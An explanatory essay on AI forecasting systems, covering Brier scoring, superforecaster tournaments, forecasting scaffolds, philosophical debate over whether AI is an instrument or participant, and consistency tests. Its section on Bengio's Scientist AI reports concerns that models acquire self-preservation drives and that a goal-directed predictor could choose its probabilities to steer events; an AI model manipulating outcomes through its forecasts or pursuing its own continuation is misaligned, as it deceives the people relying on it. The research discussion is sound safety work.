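# AI as a participant in deliberation about the future, and the weight its estimates deserve

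## What a machine forecast is and how it is scored

An AI forecaster is a system, built on one or more large language models, that researches a question about the future and returns a probability or a range. The question may concern an election, a war, a share price or the effect of a policy. Small companies such as Cassi, FutureSearch and Preseen make these systems, as do large developers such as xAI and Google DeepMind. The best systems are probably as accurate as the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing public contest between AI and human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

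People who use such estimates in deliberation, where they weigh reasons together before a decision, face two separate questions. The first is whether the system is a participant or an instrument. A participant offers reasons, responds to the reasons of others, and can be held to what it has said, while an instrument only supplies a reading that people use as evidence. The second is how much weight the estimate deserves, meaning how far people should move their own view towards it. A thermometer deserves nearly full weight on the temperature of a room, though it is only an instrument. A colleague who guesses next year's sales badly is still a full participant in the meeting, because she can object and the others can ask for her reasons, even if her figures deserve little weight. So a good record does not make a system a participant, and the fact that it isn't one is not a reason to ignore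 its estimates.

### Probabilities for single events

Advisers have long preferred to describe the future in words rather than numbers, and readers interpret those words differently. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff in 1961 to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs thought the chance of success was roughly 30%, but they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report later explained that they had meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean something better. Stating the chance as a number would have prevented that misunderstanding.

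People have long disputed whether it makes sense to assign a probability to an event that happens only once. A weather service can count how often rain fell on days like today, but there is no such record for Greece leaving the eurozone. Mill and Keynes were among those who doubted that such events have probabilities at all. Bayesians reply that the number expresses a degree of belief given the evidence, and forecasting tournaments adopt this reading because it lets them test forecasts. The test requires a question whose answer will not be open to dispute. ForecastBench, for instance, includes questions on whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a set date, which a conflict database then settles.

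### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome cannot show whether a probability was a good one. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, she may still have been right, since three in ten such events should happen. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and half of those at 80% or more, so rain was more common after higher forecasts, but the highest forecasts were much too high.

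Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The scores are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses that score as the mark of an uninformed forecast. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for the event and for its absence, so on a yes-or-no question it gives exactly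 double this score and runs from 0 to 2. The tournament papers of the 2010s used the original scale, so their scores need to be halved before being compared with those in *ForecastBench*.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under the schemes of his day, he complained, it was often easier to analyse the scoring than the weather, and the forecaster ended up "hedging" or "playing the system". The algebra that removes this temptation is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and states f. Her expected score is

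p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what she states. The term before it is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so she expects the best score when she states exactly what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were instead the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

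Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) characterises these rules, which include the logarithmic score. It penalises overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. A strictly proper rule guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares about nothing except the expected score, and the guarantee can fail when people act on the forecast and so change the outcome. An honest forecaster with poor information still gets a poor score.

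How poor depends partly on the questions. The average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Variability is b(1 − b), where b is the share of occasions on which the event happens. Forecasters can't control it. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate those occasions from the rest. The forecaster who says 30% every day has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.21. If a rival says 60% on five days out of ten and 0% on the other five, and all three wet days are among those she gave 60%, she is equally well calibrated but scores 0.12.

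A low Brier score may mean only that the questions were easy. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* analyzes 400 ForecastBench questions and finds that differences between the questions account for 62% of the variance in performance. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A Brier score of 0.10 therefore means very little without another forecaster's score on the same questions, or at least a correction for their difficulty.

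### Superforecasters

Machine forecasts are usually compared with those of people called superforecasters, a name that comes from a series of tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to events such as changes of government and military clashes. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. Its forecasters were volunteers, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer among them.

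After the first year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, and placed them in five teams of twelve. These superforecasters pulled further ahead in the second year, when they should have slipped back towards the average if their success had been luck. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. When the scores are halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, the superforecasters scored about 0.13 in a question's first week and 0.04 in its last, compared with 0.20 and 0.08 for trained volunteers in ordinary teams. The Association for Psychological Science puts the superforecasters' advantage over career intelligence staff at almost 30%.

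This came from both talent and work. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, so they had many more chances to take in news. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper on the same tournaments, concludes that such people are "partly discovered and partly created". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' numbers to the nearest ten per cent made their scores significantly worse, so the difference between 12% and 17% was informative.

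Discussion also helped. Volunteers in teams, who swapped articles, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's, did better than those who worked alone. Within teams, people who commented more tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). The human standard that people now hold machines to is therefore partly a product of deliberation.

The best human forecasters are also a fallible standard. One question in 2011 asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone. One such result doesn't show that training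 does harm, and one spectacular hit or miss doesn't show how good an AI forecaster is.

### From question to probability

Builders of AI forecasters have put much of this human procedure into software. They usually start with a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude and write a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process with set prompts and tools. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the scaffold of Cassi, whose system shared second place on ForecastBench in January 2026 and was the top AI system there by July.

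Cassi's system first generates sub-questions and search queries. For a question on whether a government will fall before June, the sub-questions might concern the size of its majority, the date of the next confidence vote and how often similar governments have fallen. The system sends the queries to Tavily, a web search service, and filters out irrelevant or outdated results. Multiple models then make forecasts from the remaining material; the January version used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another language model analyses the reasoning behind these forecasts and produces a final probability.

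For questions from a prediction platform, the system also compares its estimate with the market price, which is the probability implied by trading or by the crowd's current forecast. If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the case and may adjust the estimate. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, at a time when the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems was 0.017. The system's estimates on these questions therefore include some human judgement already in the market price, and a reader who treats that price as independent evidence counts part of that judgement twice.

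In January, xAI shared second place with Cassi using a simpler system. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. The general approach is older than either entry. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), a language model wrote search queries, ranked the articles by relevance and summarised them before forecasting. Much of the improvement since then has been in the models themselves.

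Forecasting systems differ mostly in how they combine several forecasts into one. Averaging repeated runs reduces errors that vary between runs, such as those caused by a misleading article that only one run found, but not errors that all the runs share. The Good Judgment Project combined its human forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds and raising it to a power estimated from past data. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The geometric mean of these odds is 2.41, which corresponds to a probability of 71%. Raising 2.41 to the power of 1.5 increases the probability to 79%. Moving the combined forecast further from 50% makes sense when each person has different evidence, because the group then knows more than its average member. It is harder to justify for eight runs of one model that retrieved much the same pages.

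Designers also disagree about whether to correct the final number. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a supervising agent reconciles conflicting forecasts and a statistical adjustment then counters the models' habitual biases. Cassi makes no such adjustment because its designers consider current models already broadly well calibrated.

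### A forecast for 2040

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes trying one of these systems, FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely it was that the US rate of such infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7%, in an answer that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording.

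Alexander is pleased that the forecasts are so close, but he notes that the proper test would be to wait until 2040. Even then, the scores would barely separate the two machines. If infections do not halve, the 7% forecast will score 0.005 and the 8.8% forecast will score 0.008; if they do, both will score above 0.8. Showing that a forecaster is accurate would take a long series of settled questions on which events given about a 7% chance happened about 7% of the time. Forecasters can agree without being accurate, because all three could consult the same history of failed cold vaccines and the same published plans for the project. If that material is misleading, all three could be wrong in the same way.

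The 7% may also understate the probability a donor cares about, which is that fewer people will fall ill. FutureSearch's output listed four obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds; the project's own timetable leaves little room for trials and approval; people may not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness; and the United States doesn't routinely track colds across the population, so a halving would be hard to verify. The last obstacle concerns measurement. If it lowered the estimate, 7% is too low an answer to the donor's question, though it may be a good answer to the one Alexander typed.

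A reader can find this out only because the system gave its reasons along with its number. The number can't be scored until 2040, but a virologist can dispute the first obstacle now, and the project's staff can dispute the second.

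## The view that AI is an instrument and not a participant

Some philosophers think FutureSearch's system is only an instrument and not a participant in the discussion, however sensible the four reasons it gave for its 7% forecast on respiratory infections. They argue that AI systems lack the understanding an expert needs, or that they can't take responsibility for their claims. Some AI researchers add that people would be safer with systems that only predict and have no goals. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

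### Accuracy without expertise

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI system is not an expert, even if it predicts much better than people do, and that its accuracy alone does not oblige anyone to rely on it. They start from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. On their account, an expert understands her field and exercises certain intellectual abilities in judging it. AI systems, they argue, lack the required relation to understanding and do not show those abilities.

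An epidemiologist who expects a flu wave to peak in January can say what would change if schools closed a week early, and can recognize that a new strain makes past winters a poor guide. A program that has learned only that searches for cough syrup rise two weeks before hospital admissions might match her forecasts for years. But it would fail in a winter when an advertising campaign led healthy people to search for cough syrup, and it would have no way to work out why.

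That example suits a narrow statistical program better than a language model, which can also write a sensible paragraph about school closures. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich, the argument also covers large language models, which cannot be experts and can hold only weak authority in certain contexts. The dispute is about whether such a paragraph shows understanding or only imitates people who have it. This can be partly tested. FutureSearch's system counted the lack of national data on colds as an obstacle, so one could tell it that the United States had begun to collect such data and see whether its estimate rose. If a system passed many such tests, it would be harder to say which ability it lacked.

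Human forecasters can also be accurate without being experts. One superforecaster was a retired pipe installer, and nobody concluded that he was therefore an instrument. He could take part in his team's discussions because he could object, explain himself and change his mind. An AI system's lack of expertise is a reason not to treat it as an authority on virology, but it does not settle whether the system can take part in a discussion about colds.

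Ferrario, Facchini and Termine do allow AI a part in expertise. They draw on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. When a person makes an AI system her own, they argue, a "hybrid" agent emerges that can be both an expert and an authority, and this hybrid is what others should trust. An analyst who noticed that the measurement problem had lowered the 7%, and corrected for it, might form such a hybrid with FutureSearch's system. If she only copied the 7% into a briefing, she would add nothing, and it is hard to see how she and the system could together be an expert when the system alone was not.

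Another way to defend reliance on AI is to compare it with reliance on human experts. A patient is right to trust her cardiologist even though she cannot follow his reasoning, so perhaps she may trust an AI system in the same way. Boisseau (2026) disputes this analogy in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*. Experts and AI systems are both opaque to some degree, but Boisseau denies that this makes them both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. One important difference is that another cardiologist can follow the reasoning and tell the patient if it is bad, whereas nobody, including the developer, can fully trace how a large neural network reached its output.

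Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert. Being a source of epistemic authority means roughly that its outputs can give people good reason to believe something. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" are not mutually exclusive. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also holds that some AI systems qualify as authorities because of their demonstrated reliability.

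This reply seems right where there is a record. Examinations and colleagues' opinions help a patient judge whether a cardiologist is reliable, and a long series of scored forecasts helps people judge whether an AI forecaster is. But a thermometer also has authority in this sense, so someone who thinks AI is an instrument can accept the whole reply.

Using economics as a case study, Moev (2026) argues in *Are the AI models used in science really models?* that the neural networks scientists use are measuring instruments and do not work like the main types of scientific model. The instrument label fits AI forecasters less well, because next year's election cannot cause a forecast today in the way that a room's temperature causes a thermometer's reading. At most, an AI forecaster measures how strongly the present evidence supports an outcome.

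People also know why a thermometer works. Nobody has a comparable theory of why events that a language model gives a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time, so users have to rely on its record. The philosopher Duede argues that neither the past success of deep learning in science nor a model's own past performance on new data can justify the belief that the model is reliable. That standard is strict, since people trust superforecasters mostly on their record too. The argument is strongest when a new question differs from those already scored, as a question about 2040 differs from one that closes in three months.

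### Answering for a claim

A participant in deliberation also has to answer for what she says. She owes others an explanation if they ask for one, and she loses something if she turns out to be wrong. On this argument, an AI system could understand virology perfectly and still be an instrument, because nobody can hold it accountable for what it says.

*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) applies the point to research. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and most philosophers who study this dependence think it requires trust and not just reliance. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but they don't feel betrayed if it collapses. Trust in this sense is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. An AI tool is not such an agent, and its workings are opaque, so scientists depend on it without being able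 to trust it.

The same argument applies inside organisations. *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?* grants that systems such as ChatGPT can offer justifications and respond to challenges to some extent. But an organisation's experts also hold a recognised position that carries responsibility, and an AI system cannot fill that position on its own. A person still has to interpret its outputs and pass them on.

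Current forecasting systems make it hard to tell who or what vouches for a forecast. xAI's ForecastBench entry averaged eight forecasts, so the submitted figure may not match any of them. Bridgewater's system applies a statistical adjustment to reach its final probability, and the reasons a model wrote beforehand can't explain that change. Committees also publish figures that no member proposed, but their members can adopt those figures afterwards and defend them.

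An AI system also probably loses nothing when it is wrong. If a forecast turns out badly and the developer retrains the model, its later forecasts will change, but a thermometer's readings also change when someone recalibrates it, and the thermometer loses nothing. The retrained model may have no record of the forecast. By the time the question about respiratory infections closes in 2040, the version of FutureSearch's system that gave 7% will probably be long out of use. Withdrawing a model is a penalty only if the model has some stake in continuing to run.

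However, if developers train a model on scored forecasts, the scores shape its behaviour, much as the fear of embarrassment shapes an analyst's. Penalties for bad forecasts then encourage accuracy even if nobody feels them. People also want advisers to be answerable so that anyone harmed by bad advice has someone to complain to. Training doesn't meet that need, but the developer can, because a company can lose customers or pay compensation.

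*Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that developers can be responsible for what their systems do even when the systems are opaque. This may well justify using AI in science, but it does not make the system a participant. People hold a manufacturer responsible for a faulty thermometer without treating the thermometer as a participant in the discussion.

*Of Opaque Oracles* argues instead that relying on an opaque system does not require trust. Its example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in laboratories, so tested reliability can take the place of an accountable colleague. Forecasts that resolve within months can be tested the same way. A forecast for 2040 cannot be tested that soon, so it would help to have somebody to question about how she reached it.

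Whether answerability matters also depends on the role. Anonymous reviewers of scientific papers lose almost nothing if they are wrong, yet authors have to respond to their objections. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project risked little more than a poor score, and discussion still improved their forecasts. So an adviser can contribute without suffering for her mistakes, as long as others can examine the reasons she gives.

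When Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, he exercised power over other people, who could reasonably demand that he justify the decision and bear the consequences. The joint chiefs only advised him, though he could still have asked what they meant by "a fair chance" and dismissed them for misleading him. The argument from answerability is therefore strong against letting an AI system decide, weaker against letting one advise, and weakest where people can check the advice themselves.

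### Predictors without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants AI to be an instrument by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but would not try to bring anything about. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

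The world model does not pick a single best theory. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and by how short it is, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (weight of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true).

Suppose two theories of why governments fall explain past cases equally well, but the second takes one more bit to state. The shorter theory gets a weight of 2/3 and the longer one 1/3. If the shorter theory gives a government a 10% chance of falling by June and the longer one gives it 70%, the combined estimate is 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70% = 30%. A system that had settled on the shorter theory would have answered 10% and been overconfident. Real questions involve far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would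 have to learn to approximate the sum.

The designers also want to stop the system from treating everything it reads as true. If a minister tells a newspaper that the government is safe, the training data would record that the minister said so on a certain date. The system would treat the government's safety as an open question and the minister's motives as one possible explanation of the remark. Bengio and his co-authors worry that ordinary language models pick up human drives such as self-preservation as they learn to continue human texts.

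"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that Scientist AI would be safer because a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to report a probability, and it would have no goals, meaning it would not prefer one outcome to another. The paper's example of a preference is a classifier that gives one class twice as much weight as another. Forecasters can be skewed in the same way. If developers penalise a forecaster twice as heavily for missing wars as for false alarms, and it estimates a 20% chance of war, it gets the best expected score under the weighted Brier rule by reporting 33%.

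Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor would be trained on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after people read a prediction would feed back into training. Many chatbots, by contrast, learn partly from human ratings, which reward answers for their effect on the rater. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and training would not reward that pattern.

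If a harmful scheme required 20 separate understatements, each with an independent one in ten chance of arising by accident, the probability of all 20 occurring together would be 1 in 10²⁰. This result depends heavily on independence, because the probability could be far higher if something in the training pushed the estimates down together. The proof also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and it measures the harm expected from the data, which may differ from the harm that actually occurs.

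Scientist AI is still a research plan. The 2026 paper lists requirements for turning raw text into records of who said what, but gives no finished algorithm. The AI forecasters that now compete with superforecasters run on general-purpose models, so the safety argument does not apply to them. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems cannot be agents. Bengio and his co-authors want to remove goals from AI because they think current training methods can produce them.

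Bengio, Cohen and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a predictor can influence events through the people who read its forecasts. If a minister asks for the chance of success of forty policies and adopts the one with the highest figure, the predictor has strongly influenced what the government does. If it had a goal, it could choose its figures to serve that goal. Even the goal of being accurate over the long run would be dangerous, since one way to achieve it is to make the world more predictable. A predictor without any goal can still change an outcome by forecasting it.

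Their answer is to limit the predictor's freedom to choose. Each question should have one correct probability given the theories and the data, so the predictor could not pick an answer for its effects. This fails for questions that assume something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X has no chance of being true, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer would count as correct. The designers would therefore reject such questions. They would also ask for some forecasts on the assumption that nobody will read them, and the system would keep no memory from one question to the next.

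These measures address the risk that the predictor itself steers events, but users could still use it to do so. A user could ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. This loop would behave like an agent, even though the goal came from the user. Some designs include such a loop on purpose. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one in which separate software might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would estimate the likely consequences before anything was installed.

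With the planned safeguard, the system would first estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm, and withhold the answer if the increase passed a set threshold. The predictor itself would still have no preferences, but the complete system would choose what to tell people based on the effects of telling them, something the design otherwise removes. People would have to decide what counts as harm and how much to accept, and anyone who relied on the system for advice would have reason to ask who made those choices.

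## The view that AI can take part as an agent

Many philosophers share Bengio's assumption that AI systems can have goals, because they define an agent by how it functions rather than by what it is made of. On this functional account, an agent is anything that has aims and a representation of the world, and acts on both. People, dogs, companies and computer programs could all qualify.

### Conditions for agency

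The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for agency. An agent has beliefs, or at least internal states that encode how things are. It has goals, which encode how it would like things to be. And it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with its beliefs. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is tea in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

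List gives firms, courts and states as examples of agents without a single mind. Economists explain what a firm does by assuming that it seeks profit and has beliefs about its market. List argues that if people cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it really is one. The pedestrians on a street do not together form an agent, because treating them as one does not help explain what they do.

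A group can even hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder broke a contract. One thinks the contract was valid and the builder breached its terms. Another thinks it was valid but he kept to it. The third thinks he breached its terms but the contract was never valid. Two of the three think the contract was valid, and two think he breached its terms, so a court that votes on each question separately finds against the builder, although two of the judges think he should win. That verdict belongs to the court, and if a court can hold a view in this way, the lack of a human mind does not by itself stop an AI system from holding one.

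Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as if it had beliefs and goals and checks whether this predicts its behaviour well. For Dennett, anything that passes the test is an agent. For List, passing is only good evidence that the three conditions hold. The difference matters for language models because they learn from human writing and might sound like agents even if nothing inside them worked like a belief or a goal.

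AI forecasters meet List's conditions to different degrees. A system that estimates how likely a government is to fall by June collects polls and the dates of confidence votes, and its estimate depends on what it finds. The estimate seems to represent the world, though people dispute whether it amounts to belief.

It is less clear whether these systems have goals. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose instructions state that its estimates will be scored for accuracy. The goal comes from outside the system, but founders also give a company its purpose when they write its charter. It matters more whether the goal guides the system when circumstances change. If a search finds nothing useful and the system tries another, the goal helps explain why. Cassi's system mostly follows steps that its designers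 fixed, so its goal seems to belong more to them.

The condition on action is the hardest to meet in more than a trivial sense. An AI forecaster can search the web and sometimes run code, but only to produce a single report. List says that some systems with limited capacities may be best viewed as advanced tools. A thermostat registers the temperature, has a target and switches on the heating. If that is enough to meet the three conditions, they are too weak to show that something can take part in a discussion.

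List sets stricter conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on that judgement, must have the information to do so, and must control what it does. A language model can write a sensible paragraph on whether to publish a forecast that might start a bank run. But it may not know who will read the forecast, and it often has little choice about giving one. Yuan and colleagues' forecaster has to return a probability, a brief explanation, up to five reasons on each side and up to five key uncertainties, in a format that has no option to decline.

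The most relevant of List's ideas for deliberation is "conversability", a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Others can challenge a conversable agent with reasons, and it can justify itself or change course. List has moral reasons in mind, but one can also challenge a forecast with facts. An AI forecaster is responding to reasons, rather than just giving way, if it changes its estimate after a good objection and keeps it after a bad one.

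One objection is that firms are conversable only because the people in them are, and an AI system has no people in it. List's reply is that different mechanisms could produce the same capacity. He wrote before ChatGPT existed and did not claim that any AI system was conversable yet. Today's models can at least keep up a conversation, but being able to answer objections does not make a model accountable for its claims.

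Other philosophers reject the functional account. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) mentions Wang, who argues that AI lacks human-like understanding, and Swanepoel, who ties agency to intentional action. More evidence about what AI forecasters can do may not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what it would show.

### Whether a stated probability is a degree of belief

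When a committee member says that a war is 70% likely, she is telling the others how confident she is. An AI forecaster that says 70% might also be reporting its confidence, or it might only be producing a useful number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that language models plausibly have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

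Part of the evidence comes from probes, small networks that researchers train to read a larger model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true. The model therefore contains information about truth, but this information need not work like a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed if it were detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

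Even if models have degrees of belief, the methods for measuring them may be poor. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or look up the probability it assigns to the word "true". Keeling and Street find problems with all three methods.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random, so any confidence level it states is one of several it might have stated. Repeating the question helps, but the spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how predictable the draws are. A model that answers "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% of the time at 2. Changing this setting does not change what the model believes, so at most one of these figures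 can be its degree of belief.

Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained, since that choice is not arbitrary. But they still see no explanation of why how often the model gives an answer should match its confidence in that answer. Looking up the token probability does not solve this problem, because it measures how likely a word is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true.

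Whether a model believes its forecast matters little to someone who wants only an accurate number. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained a second model to predict "yes" or "no" and used its probability for "yes" as the forecast. The question matters more to someone who wants the system to take part in a discussion, because asking it to defend its view assumes that it has one.

Herrmann and Levinstein offer a way to investigate this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They give four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief:

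- **Accuracy:** it tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** it fits with the model's other beliefs according to logic and probability.
- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on geography also works on medicine.
- **Use:** it affects what the model does.

A model can partly meet a criterion. They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Many structures in a large network might look coherent by accident.

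*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a strict coherence test to estimates taken from probes. In every model and subject tested, at most 0.206% of statement pairs satisfied all four of the test's rules. However, the test allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, so this figure does not show how large the violations were. Some of the violations may also come from the probes.

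### Consistency tests

Researchers can test whether an AI forecaster's stated probabilities are coherent without looking inside the model, by asking it several logically related questions and comparing the answers. They don't have to wait for the events, so the method also works for distant forecasts. FutureSearch's system, for example, gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections would halve by 2040. If it had also given a 10% chance that they would halve by 2035, at least one answer would have to be wrong.

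*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A trader sells it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, and each ticket pays a dollar if that party wins. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so she earns at least 20 cents whoever wins.

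They tested ten rules on several models, including o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often o1-mini failed five of the rules, on questions from forecasting platforms and on questions that a language model wrote from news articles.

| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
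|---|---|---|
| P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording a question does not change its probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

The model broke the third and fourth rules less often, probably because they allow a range of answers while the others require an exact match. Some failures are noise, since a model can answer the same question slightly differently on different runs.

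More consistent models tended to be more accurate. For the last rule in the table, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the first rule it was 0.60 and −0.36, so that rule was a poor guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency is also easy to fake, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the first two rules but gives no useful information.

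Results since then are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested. It compared probabilities for different outcomes of the same event, which may be easier to keep consistent than answers to separate questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made it more consistent, even though nobody had trained it for consistency.

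Yuan and colleagues asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster each question separately and found large violations of the rules of probability. P(A) and P(not A) should sum to 1, but the average squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points. The probabilities of three or more outcomes should also sum to 1 when exactly one of them must happen, and there the corresponding gap was about 47 points. Averaging ten runs reduced violations of these two rules by only 42%, so noise was probably not the whole cause.

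One of their examples shows that such errors are hard to correct because logic alone doesn't determine which estimate to change. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These estimates are inconsistent, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Moving both to 45% makes them consistent. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both estimates improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the second estimate improves, but the first, which was correct, becomes wrong.

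Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. People do something similar when they notice that their views conflict and reconsider their reasons, but here the original forecaster didn't do the revising. Someone who wanted to question a single participant would have to treat the two models as one system, much as List treats a court.

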